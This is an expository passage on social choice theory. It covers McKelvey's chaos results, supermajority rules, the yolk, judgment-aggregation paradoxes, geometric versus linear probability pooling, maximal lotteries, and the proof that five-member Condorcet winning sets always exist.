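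With three or more issues, taking the median on each issue separately can produce a position that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose each of three legislators wants 9 billion for a different programme and nothing for the other two. The median for every programme is zero, so none gets any money. Yet all three would prefer giving 3 billion to each programme, because that is closer to what each of them wants.

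### Plott's condition and McKelvey's theorem

We can also look for a position that no majority would abandon for any other, however the issues are divided. Suppose that each voter has an ideal point and always prefers the closer of two positions. If more than half of the ideal points lie strictly on one side of a line through a proposed point, a majority will prefer a small enough step towards that side. A stable point must therefore have no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side of any line through it.

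Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how demanding the condition for a stable position is. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) explains the condition, which applies when at most one voter's ideal point is at the proposed position. All the other voters must form pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions. Suppose five voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (−200, 0), (300, 0), (0, 100) and (0, −400). The point (0, 0) is stable because the second and third voters want to move in opposite directions, and so do the fourth and fifth. If the third voter's ideal point moves from (300, 0) to (300, 10), the point (−0.1, 5) beats (0, 0) by 3 votes to 2.

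The balance need not be exact if several voters share the same ideal point. If two of five voters share a position, it can be stable even though the other three do not balance. McKelvey and colleagues extended Plott's result to electorates so large that we can treat them as continuous. In such an electorate, any wedge of directions from a stable point must contain exactly the same share of voters as the opposite wedge. They concluded that a stable point would be rare even with so many voters.

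Without one, majority voting can wander a long way. Suppose person 1 has an ideal point at (0, 0), person 2 at (60, 0) and person 3 at (0, 60), and a vote takes place on each proposal in this table against the one above it:

| Proposal | Distance from person 1 | Distance from person 2 | Distance from person 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| (20, −19) | 27.6 | 44.3 | 81.5 | 1 and 2 |
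| (−19, −19) | 26.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 1 and 3 |
| (78, 78) | 110.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 2 and 3 |

The first proposal is the mean of the three people's ideal points. After three majority votes, the group is far outside the triangle formed by those points, at a position that all three people like less than the mean. Each vote moves the proposal to the other side of the line through two people's ideal points, slightly closer to the line than it was before, so those two people gain a little while the third may lose a lot. Repeating the three votes leads to (136, 136), then (194, 194), and so on without limit.

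In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that, in general, if there is no stable point, someone who controls the agenda can choose a series of majority votes that leads from any position to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result beyond preferences based on distance, showing that it holds for almost any two points under fairly weak assumptions. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) shows that when a stable point does exist, an agenda can lead to it from anywhere.

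William Riker and others inferred that political outcomes are arbitrary and depend on the details of institutions. This goes beyond the theorem, which proves only that a path exists, not that anyone would take it. In the example, the path is followed only if someone chooses each proposal carefully, the voters never look ahead, and nobody proposes going back to (20, 20), which would win unanimously. Experiments can test whether actual committees behave like this.

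### Requiring more than a simple majority

One way to prevent cycles in majority voting is to require a larger majority for any change. Cycles can occur even when the required majority is close to unanimity, but Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that a 64 percent requirement prevents them if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) then proved, under more general conditions, that with a 64 percent rule no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite position.

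The simplest case is a population whose ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one without dents or holes. If the region is a triangle, the mean is one third of the way up from the base. A line through the mean, parallel to the base, cuts off a smaller triangle with 2/3 of the height and therefore (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. The other 5/9 of the voters are below the line and would support a small step downwards. No line through the mean of any convex region in the plane leaves a larger share on one side. The people who prefer an alternative to the mean all lie on one side of some line through the mean, so no alternative can win more than 5/9 of the vote against the mean.

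In d dimensions, the worst shape is a pyramid or cone, and the same calculation gives a limit of 1 − (d/(d+1))ᵈ. This is 50 percent for one dimension, 55.6 percent for two and 57.8 percent for three. The limit never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, however many issues there are (e is the base of natural logarithms). Millions of people who disagree on hundreds of issues can therefore have an average position that no 64 percent majority would abandon.

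The limit of 63.2 percent applies to all log-concave distributions of ideal points, meaning those where the logarithm of the density of voters never curves upwards along any line. Uniform distributions over convex regions and bell-shaped distributions qualify, but polarised populations do not, because the density falls between two clusters and then rises again. If 70 percent of people share one position and 30 percent share another, the mean lies between them, and the 70 percent would vote for a position closer to their own.

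In that population the larger group's position would at least be stable. With three or more separate clusters, there may be no stable position. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe the worst case, which Joseph Greenberg identified in 1979. In d dimensions, equal groups sit at d + 1 corners, such as those of a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. For any position, there is an alternative that all but one of the groups prefer. A rule that guarantees stability must therefore require 2/3 of the vote in two dimensions, 3/4 in three and 10/11 in ten. Greenberg showed that these requirements are always enough when preferences are continuous and convex.

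Crès and Ünver argue that real disagreements are less awkward because a few ideological dimensions link many issues. They cite Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that two dimensions explain more than 80 percent of the variation in votes in nearly every US Congress. In Crès and Ünver's model, each voter has an ideal point at a different corner of Greenberg's arrangement, but candidates can vary their platforms along only a few dimensions, chosen at random. As the numbers of issues and voters grow, the voters look increasingly symmetrical within those dimensions, and the mean almost certainly becomes stable under simple majority rule. This result depends heavily on the random choice of dimensions. Parties have good reason to campaign on issues that divide people, and a dimension chosen for that reason could keep the clusters apart.

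Raising the required majority also protects positions other than the mean. If people are spread along a line, a 64 percent rule leaves any position between the 36th and 64th percentiles in place, so the result may depend on where the group started. Gershkov and colleagues add that Caplin and Nalebuff do not explain how a group would reach the mean, given that people would exaggerate if asked for their ideal points.

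### The uncovered set in large electorates

Another approach keeps simple majority rule and accepts a small region instead of a single point. One position covers another if it beats that position and everything that position beats. A covered position is a poor choice because a single alternative does better against the other positions. The uncovered set consists of the positions that no other position covers. Ties aside, if x is in this set and y is any other position, x either beats y or beats something that beats y.

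The size of the uncovered set depends on how close voters come to Plott's balance. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If all median lines meet at one point, that point is stable. Otherwise, the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them, called the yolk, measures how far they are from meeting. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) explains that, with an odd number of voters and a yolk of radius r, a position at distance d from the yolk's centre beats every position more than d + 2r from that centre. One majority vote can therefore move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre.

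This also keeps the uncovered set within 4r of the centre. A position more than 4r from the centre can beat only positions more than 2r from the centre, and the centre beats all of those too. The centre therefore covers every position more than 4r away. Miller and Godfrey report that the uncovered set typically extends only about 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

In the example with three people, the yolk has a radius of about 17.6, so 4r is about 70 and the limit excludes nothing inside the triangle. The limit is much more useful for large groups. When researchers drew ideal points at random from a square with sides of length 10, the yolk's average radius was 0.66 for 25 voters, 0.44 for 75, and about 0.175 for groups of 701 to 1,001. In a single group of 2,001, the yolk had a radius of about 0.10. That group's uncovered set fits in a circle that takes up about half a percent of the square, and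 an agenda-setter would need at least 25 successive votes to move the group from the centre of the yolk to a point 5 units away. McKelvey's paths still exist in such a group, but they are long. Feld, Grofman and Miller add that an agenda that moves a group towards the centre is easier to design than one that moves it outwards.

Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, study electorates whose voters' ideal points are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution over two or more dimensions. They show that, with probability one, there is no stable point at any finite size, but the uncovered set shrinks towards the centre of the distribution as the electorate grows. Two parties that care only about winning would choose platforms inside this set, so their platforms would also approach the centre. Slight asymmetry makes little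 difference, because it cannot suddenly enlarge the uncovered set to include distant positions.

Uncertainty about what people want can make the remaining instability unimportant. In *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019) replace each ideal point with a ball, to allow for imprecise preferences or a cautious planner. They prove that an undominated position first exists when the balls are as large as the yolk, and that it is the yolk's centre. For the group of 2,001, an imprecision of 0.10 on a scale of 10 would be enough, and most people could not state their own views that precisely.

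All of this depends on the population having a centre. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that the yolk of a random sample almost surely shrinks to nothing as the sample grows, if there is a point where every line through it, or the equivalent in higher dimensions, splits the underlying population in half. With a million people at each corner of the triangle, no such point exists, and the yolk's radius is 17.6, the same as for three people.

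## Combining contradictory judgements and probabilities

People disagree about what is true as well as about what they want. Judgements are logically connected, so a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Kornhauser and Sager described a legal example in 1986. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), and not otherwise. Three judges hold these views:

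| | p (valid contract) | q (breach) | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the doctrinal paradox, each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises and wins if it votes on the verdict.

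*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case, in which three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different claim, so all three reject the sacrifice, even though each claim has a 2–1 majority.

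A group can also contradict itself over a series of votes. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority refuses, the party's budget may not add up, even if every member's own budget does.

### Condorcet's cycle as a set of judgements

A ranking of three alternatives is a set of answers to three yes-or-no questions, so Condorcet's cycle has the same structure:

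| | Is A better than B? | Is B better than C? | Is A better than C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | yes |
| BCA | no | yes | no |
| CAB | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers match those of the judges exactly, with transitivity in place of the law of contract.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the list of questions allows three or more judgements that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is dropped. Two contradictory judgements can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have had to accept both. Three majorities need not share a member. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a test for when majority voting is safe, which is met if the constraints on people's answers can be written as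 conditions that each involve at most two questions. "If we build the road, we must charge a toll" passes the test, but "we can afford only two of these three projects" does not.

### The theorems

List and Pettit asked whether any other rule could do better. They required the group's judgements to be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). They also set three conditions for the rule:

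- it works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and logically closed individual judgements (universal domain);
- it treats people alike (anonymity);
- it treats propositions alike, so that if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither (systematicity).

They proved that no rule can do all this if the questions include p, q and "p and q". The doctrinal paradox is almost a proof by itself. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. In the court, p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which also contradict each other.

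The argument extends to larger groups. For any odd number of people, we can start with the three judges and add people in pairs, one accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both, which keeps support for the three propositions equal. For an even number, support is equal if half the group accepts both p and q and half rejects both.

Systematicity is stronger than Arrow's independence condition, and anonymity is stronger than a ban on dictators. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved a result closer to Arrow's. Their independence condition requires only that the group's judgement on a proposition depend on people's judgements about that proposition. They also require the group to accept any proposition that everyone accepts. If the propositions are closely enough connected, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy these two conditions together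 with universal domain and complete, consistent group judgements.

The main requirement is that a chain of inferences connects every proposition to every other, where each step may use further assumptions. Rankings meet this requirement. For example, if B is better than C, then "A is better than B" implies "A is better than C". A group that can settle one of these questions can therefore settle all of them, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties as a special case.

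The court's questions are less closely connected, and a simple rule satisfies Dietrich and List's conditions there without a dictator. The court accepts each of p, q and "p and q" only if every judge does. Every judge accepts "p and q" exactly when every judge accepts both p and q, so the court is always consistent. But the rule is heavily biased towards rejection, because one judge is enough to reject a claim. That might suit a criminal trial, but a population of a million would reject almost everything.

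### What it costs to be consistent

Majority judgements are consistent if people can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question. This condition is the counterpart of single-peaked preferences, and a large population is just as unlikely to meet it exactly.

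Without such agreement, the group can vote on the premises and deduce the rest. This makes sense for a court that must give reasons, but it would impose the pay cut on three workers who all oppose it. It also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 2 believes q but thinks the defendant is not liable, and can secure that verdict by voting against q. The group must also agree on which propositions are premises. If it takes questions in some order and lets earlier answers settle later ones, whoever chooses the order can choose the result. For example, a court that first decides there was a contract but no liability must conclude there was no breach.

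Another method chooses the consistent set of judgements that differs from people's answers the fewest times. For rankings without ties, this is the Kemeny rule. In the safety example, it rejects the pay cut and one of the three premises, which seems better than overruling everyone. For the judges, it gives a three-way tie, because each judge's views differ from the others' answers four times in total.

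The tie depends on how the questions are written. If the list includes p twice in different words, adopting the views of judge 1 or judge 3 produces five disagreements, while adopting those of judge 2 produces six. Judge 2's position is no longer tied with the others, although no judge has changed their mind. Adding alternatives can change a Borda result in a similar way. The method also violates independence, so here too people can gain by misreporting their views.

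A group can avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. If no contradiction needs more than three propositions, the group can stay consistent by accepting only those that more than two thirds of its members support. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, who supports all three propositions, so they cannot contradict each other if that person's views are consistent. When the group ranks 20 alternatives, a cycle can include all 20, so the threshold rises to 95 percent.

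The group may also fail to draw obvious conclusions. Suppose 40 people out of 100 accept both p and q, 30 accept only p and 30 accept only q. With a two-thirds threshold, the group accepts p and q separately, each with 70 votes, but takes no position on "p and q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if we require the group to accept whatever follows from its judgements and keep Dietrich and List's other conditions, only oligarchies, whose members hold vetoes, are possible for the same closely connected questions.

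### Pooling probabilities

If people report probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, averaging them gives a consistent result. Suppose the three judges are certain of their answers. The average probability is 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for both being true, and one person could hold all these probabilities. The contradiction returns only if the court then treats everything above one half as true.

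This kind of averaging is called linear pooling. Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities for each possible state of the world, takes the appropriate root (the square root for two people) and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, compares the two methods for a pair of gentlemen considering a duel. Duellist 1 would win if he is stronger. Duellist 2 would win if he is stronger, or if they are equally strong but he has a better weapon. They then learn that duellist 2 does not have a better weapon. Under Bayes' rule, each rules out that possibility and rescales the other two:

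| | 1 stronger | 2 stronger | 2 better armed | 1 stronger, after news | 2 stronger, after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duellist 1 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Duellist 2 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear: pool, then update | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Linear: update, then pool | | | | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| Geometric: either order | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | 80.5% | 19.5% |

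With linear pooling, the answer depends on whether the group pools its probabilities before or after updating on the news. Duellist 1 had given the news a probability of 90 percent, and duellist 2 only 30 percent. If the group pools first and then updates, duellist 1's view gets three times the weight of duellist 2's because he predicted the news better. The two views keep equal weight if each man updates before the group pools.

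Geometric pooling avoids this because it depends on ratios. Duellist 1 thinks he is 17 times as likely as his rival to be the stronger man, while duellist 2 thinks the chances are equal. The pooled ratio is √17, or about 4.1 to 1, and ruling out the third possibility doesn't change it. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states, geometric pooling is the only continuous method that respects unanimous beliefs and gives the same result whether the group pools its beliefs before or after learning something new. A group whose method lacks this last property may abandon its own plans when expected news arrives, or accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

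Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. If one person in a million gives a state zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, provided that person has any weight. The result can also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we merge the two cases in which duellist 2 wins, duellist 1's chance changes from 50.4 percent to exactly 50. Linear pooling gives 50 percent either way. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities often change when they notice finer distinctions, so linear pooling is less stable in practice than it looks.

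Both methods can give badly wrong answers when people have private evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, replacing it afterwards, and see only their own. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Both people draw white. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both answer 10 percent, and either method of pooling gives 10 percent too. But only someone who had drawn a white ball would give this answer, so the observer can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

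If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion. A group should therefore let people share their evidence before it combines their probabilities, although sharing evidence is much harder for millions of people than for two.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The duel shows what can go wrong when they don't. In the original version, from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 percent, fighting is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each man, so both prefer to fight. But if we give them equal weight, the total utility of a duel is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so a duel is worse than no duel whatever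 the probabilities are.

Unequal weights can make the group favour the duel, but only if they are extreme. If the group adopts duellist 1's probabilities, it must give his utility more than 41 times the weight of his rival's. If its probabilities lie between the two men's, the weights must be even more unequal.

The problem also arises with less dramatic preferences. Suppose one person thinks rain is likely and prefers x to y, while another thinks rain is unlikely and prefers y to x. Both could prefer "x if it rains, y if it doesn't" to the reverse. Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of subjective probability, any two people who differ in their probabilities and have opposite preferences between some pair of outcomes will agree on infinitely many choices of this kind.

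Such agreements make it impossible to extend Harsanyi's theorem directly. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They proved that if the group must also adopt unanimous beliefs and make Pareto-optimal decisions, one person must dictate its beliefs. Mongin's 1995 theorem requires the group to maximise expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values are varied enough, someone must dictate the group's beliefs or its values, and under the strong Pareto condition no rule meets these requirements.

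Mongin blames the Pareto condition, because it also applies to what he calls spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hope it will end the country's old way of life, and the others want it because they expect it to change very little. Mongin argues that an outside organisation that could fund the bridge cannot appeal to this agreement, because the only reasons it has to go on contradict each other. This shows only that unanimity has not settled whether the bridge is a good idea.

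That seems right for the bridge and the duel, but it means that a group must know why people want something, which their choices alone may not reveal. Dietrich notes that we can infer beliefs from choices only if we assume that people value a given outcome the same in every state of the world.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limit the Pareto condition to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, so it does not apply to the duel. They prove that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of individual probabilities.

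The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition doesn't directly require the group to respect people's beliefs. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers exactly 50 percent likely. Each person is indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and the reverse. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also consider the event 50 percent likely. The rest of the proof extends this to all events. Excluding negative weights and dictators requires further conditions.

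This restores a version of Harsanyi's theorem, but it also brings back linear pooling, which conflicts with Bayes' rule. Dietrich's alternative adds utilities and pools probabilities geometrically. It keeps the Pareto condition only when people agree on the probability of every event, which would hardly ever happen in a population of millions.

People can also agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. In Dietrich's example, everyone is confident that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers predicted this and were telling the truth, while others believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted Pareto condition still applies to their shared preference for remaining.

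*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection about private information. Suppose exactly one of three states is true, and one person knows it isn't the third while another knows it isn't the first. Each considers the remaining two equally likely, so both give the second state a probability of 50 percent. Both would accept a bet that pays 10 if the second state is false and loses 8 if it is true. The restricted condition requires the group to accept the bet too, even though its members' combined knowledge shows that the second state is true and the bet will lose.

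A later proposal keeps more of the original Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's choice, whether or not anyone holds those beliefs. The duel fails this test because duellist 1's choice is justified only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and duellist 2's only if that same chance is below 1/6. The test allows an exchange between two people who each prefer what the other has, because it depends on their different tastes and not on a disagreement about the facts.

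## Choosing a lottery or a small set of positions

The rules in the earlier sections are meant to produce one ranking, one position or one set of judgements. A group that chooses among several alternatives by lottery, or adopts a few of them together, can satisfy majority conditions that no single alternative can meet.

### Drawing one voter

Under random dictatorship, the group draws one person at random, with equal chances, and adopts that person's favourite option. If three blocs of a million people favour A, B and C respectively, each option has a one-third chance. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome.

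Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that hardly any other lottery has this advantage. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) credit a corollary of his theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein. If there are at least three alternatives, a rule that never rewards dishonesty and never picks an alternative when everybody prefers the same other one must draw a voter and adopt that voter's favourite. If the rule also treats people alike, it must give them equal chances of being drawn. This is much better than the result without chance, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only an ordinary dictator.

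Random dictatorship has the drawback of using only first choices. Suppose half the population ranks X first and Y last, the other half does the reverse, and everyone ranks Z second and likes it almost as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship never picks Z. It also gives an alternative only a five-in-six chance of winning when five sixths of the population put it first.

### Maximal lotteries

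A maximal lottery uses majority margins instead of first choices. Kreweras considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. They come from a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative, and the player whose alternative wins the majority vote collects the margin from the other. In the nine-person cycle from an earlier section, four people rank ABC, three CAB and two BCA, so A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The first player's winnings are:

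| | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player names A | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Player names B | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Player names C | 1 | −3 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Neither player has an advantage in this game, and in a three-way cycle the average result against each of the opponent's choices must be exactly zero. If the player names A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, this gives three equations:

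- against A, c − 5b = 0, so c = 5b;
- against B, 5a − 3c = 0, so a = 3b;
- against C, 3b − a = 0, which again gives a = 3b.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so A has a chance of 3/9, B of 1/9 and C of 5/9.

Each alternative's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore has the best chance, although the Kemeny ranking of the same votes puts it last. C does well because only B beats it, and a good player of the game seldom names B because B loses so heavily to A. The probabilities show which choices are safe against an opponent, not how much public support each has.

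John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every profile has a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty, so the choice can be random only when no alternative beats all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of training AI systems that also optimises directly against pairwise preferences.

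### The case for maximal lotteries, and some oddities

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that two consistency conditions single out maximal lotteries. Population-consistency requires that if the north and south of a country would each choose the same lottery, the whole country should choose it too. Composition-consistency concerns near-copies of an alternative, which every voter ranks next to each other. Adding near-copies of B should not change A's chance, and B and its copies should split B's original chance in the proportions they would get in a vote among themselves.

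Only very indecisive rules can meet both conditions without using chance. The Borda rule passes the merging test but fails the copies test. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 people preferred A to B, yet adding nine inferior versions of B made B the winner. A maximal lottery still picks A with certainty. Split Cycle also resists copies, but like every rule without chance that always elects a Condorcet winner, it can give inconsistent results when two electorates merge. Random dictatorship passes the merging test but fails composition-consistency, though only because it may divide B's probability among the copies in the wrong proportions.

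The original theorem described a population only by the share of people holding each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend it to finite numbers of voters and note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever that number is odd. The theorem still requires an unlimited number of possible alternatives. With a fixed finite list, slightly different rules can meet the same conditions.

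These conditions do not rule out spoilers. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example based on Condorcet's cycle. If two of three voters prefer A to B, A wins with certainty. Adding C can create a cycle in which each option has a one-third chance of winning. B's chance then rises from zero to a third, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Gibbard's result implies. Suppose one of the four people who rank ABC in the nine-person example pretends to prefer B to A. A's margin over B falls from 5 to 3, and the chances become 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. Ranking A lower has raised the chance of this voter's favourite, A, from 33 to 43 percent and cut the chance of their least favourite, C, from 56 to 43 percent. This incentive to misreport is hard to defend to voters, even if few of them could work out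 how to exploit it.

The lottery can also change suddenly. If C's majority over A shrinks toward zero while the other two margins stay at 5 and 3, A's chance approaches 3/8. Once A has any majority over C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its chance jumps to 1. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that a shift in the make-up of the population can noticeably change the probabilities even when no majority reverses. As a remedy, it proposes choosing the lottery whose worst result over a range of plausible populations is best.

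### Settling public questions by chance

Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would consider a lottery for the US presidency a failure of deliberative democracy. But they point out that the Athenians chose officials by lot, and that a small group might be happy to use a lottery to decide where to hold its next meeting. If the same group makes many such decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out. With a single decision, people who dislike risk may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that is better on average.

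They also argue that maximal lotteries leave relatively little to chance. In simulations with up to 30 alternatives, on average fewer than four had any chance of winning, whereas random dictatorship usually gives a chance to every alternative that is someone's favourite.

A deeper problem is that the majority guarantee applies only before the draw. In the nine-person example, no alternative beats the lottery on average. But if the lottery picks C, six of the nine people would rather have B, and they can reasonably ask why they should accept the result. If they agreed to the lottery as a fair procedure, they have a reason to accept C, but that does not make C the group's position.

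The objection no longer applies if the group can divide what it is choosing. The probabilities can then be used as shares of a budget or of broadcasting time, so A gets three ninths, B one ninth and C five ninths, and nobody needs to draw lots. This would work for a radio station choosing among three music styles, but not for a country choosing among three criminal codes.

### Condorcet winning sets

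A group can also adopt several alternatives instead of one. In a Condorcet winning set, no majority prefers any single alternative outside the set to every alternative in it. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. With the three blocs of a million, A and B form such a set, because only one of the three blocs, the people who rank CAB, prefers C to both.

A larger cycle does not always require a larger set. If six voters' rankings of six alternatives form a cycle in which every alternative loses to another by 5–1, two alternatives on opposite sides of the cycle are enough, because at most two of the six voters prefer any given outsider to both.

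Two positions are not always enough. Suppose A, B and C each come in five versions. A third of the population ranks all the As above all the Bs and all the Bs above all the Cs. Another third uses the order BCA, and the last third uses CAB. Each third is split into five equal groups, which rank the versions of each letter in the orders 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234, one order per group. In a population of three million, this makes 15 groups of 200,000.

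If we choose two As, the two million people who rank the Cs above the As prefer any C to both. If we choose an A and a B, four fifths of the population prefer another version of A to the chosen one. Two thirds of those people also rank the As above the Bs, so 8/15 of the population, or 1.6 million people, prefer that other version to both members of the pair. The same argument rules out every other pair. Choosing one version of each letter works, because no more than 800,000 people prefer any given outsider to all three.

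For a long time, the best guaranteed limit on the set's size grew with the number of alternatives. Some alternative always beats or ties with at least half of the others, so we can put it in the set, remove those it beats or ties with, and repeat. This gives at most 5 members for 20 alternatives and at most 20 for a million. A 2020 result on committees implied that 32 members are always enough, however many alternatives or voters there are. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five.

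### Why five are enough

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It uses a lottery D over the alternatives, although the final result involves no chance. Each person's ranking is laid out from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, where each alternative occupies an interval as long as its probability in D. An alternative's score with that person is the point where its interval begins, which equals the chance that the person prefers it to a random draw from D. We also choose a threshold t between 0 and 1.

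1. We can choose D so that no alternative scores above t with more than a share 1 − t of the population. Drawing from D is like picking a random point on a person's scale and taking the alternative whose stretch contains it. That stretch begins no later than the point, so the drawn alternative scores above t with at most 1 − t of people on average. If D uses only the alternatives that score above t with the most people, this limit on the average is also a limit for every alternative. Changing D changes the scores, so it is not obvious that such a lottery exists, but Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that it does.
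2. Now draw k members from D. Call a person satisfied if some member's stretch ends above t. A draw can fail to satisfy someone only if the random point is no higher than t, so all k draws fail with a probability of at most tᵏ. On average, then, at most a share tᵏ of people are unsatisfied, and some particular set must do at least as well as the average.
3. Suppose a satisfied person prefers an outsider to every member of that set. The outsider's stretch begins where the satisfying member's stretch ends or later, so the outsider scores above t. By step 1, at most 1 − t of people can be in this position. Adding everyone who is unsatisfied gives a limit of 1 − t + tᵏ.

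With five members, the best threshold is about 0.669. The limit is then 33.1 percent plus 13.4 percent, or 46.5 percent, which is less than a majority. With four members, the lowest limit the formula gives is 52.8 percent, so the proof narrowly fails.

The table compares the limits from the two proofs with the worst cases that researchers know how to construct. Each figure is the share of people who may prefer some outsider to every member of the best set of that size:

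| Members | Known worst cases approach | Limit proved in 2024 | Limit from 1 − t + tᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| 6 | 28.6% | 47.7% | 41.8% |

### Between three and five

Zilberstein, Martins and Berker wrote in *MILP the Gap* (October 2026) that it was still unknown whether three or four members always suffice. They used a computer to search for the worst population, describing it by the share of people who hold each ranking, so their results apply to any number of voters. With up to eight alternatives, three members are always enough. Pairs first fail with seven alternatives, where some population has a majority of 52.4 percent against every pair. Searches that allowed unlimited versions of each alternative, as in the example with five versions, found no case that needs four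 members, but they did not cover every possibility.

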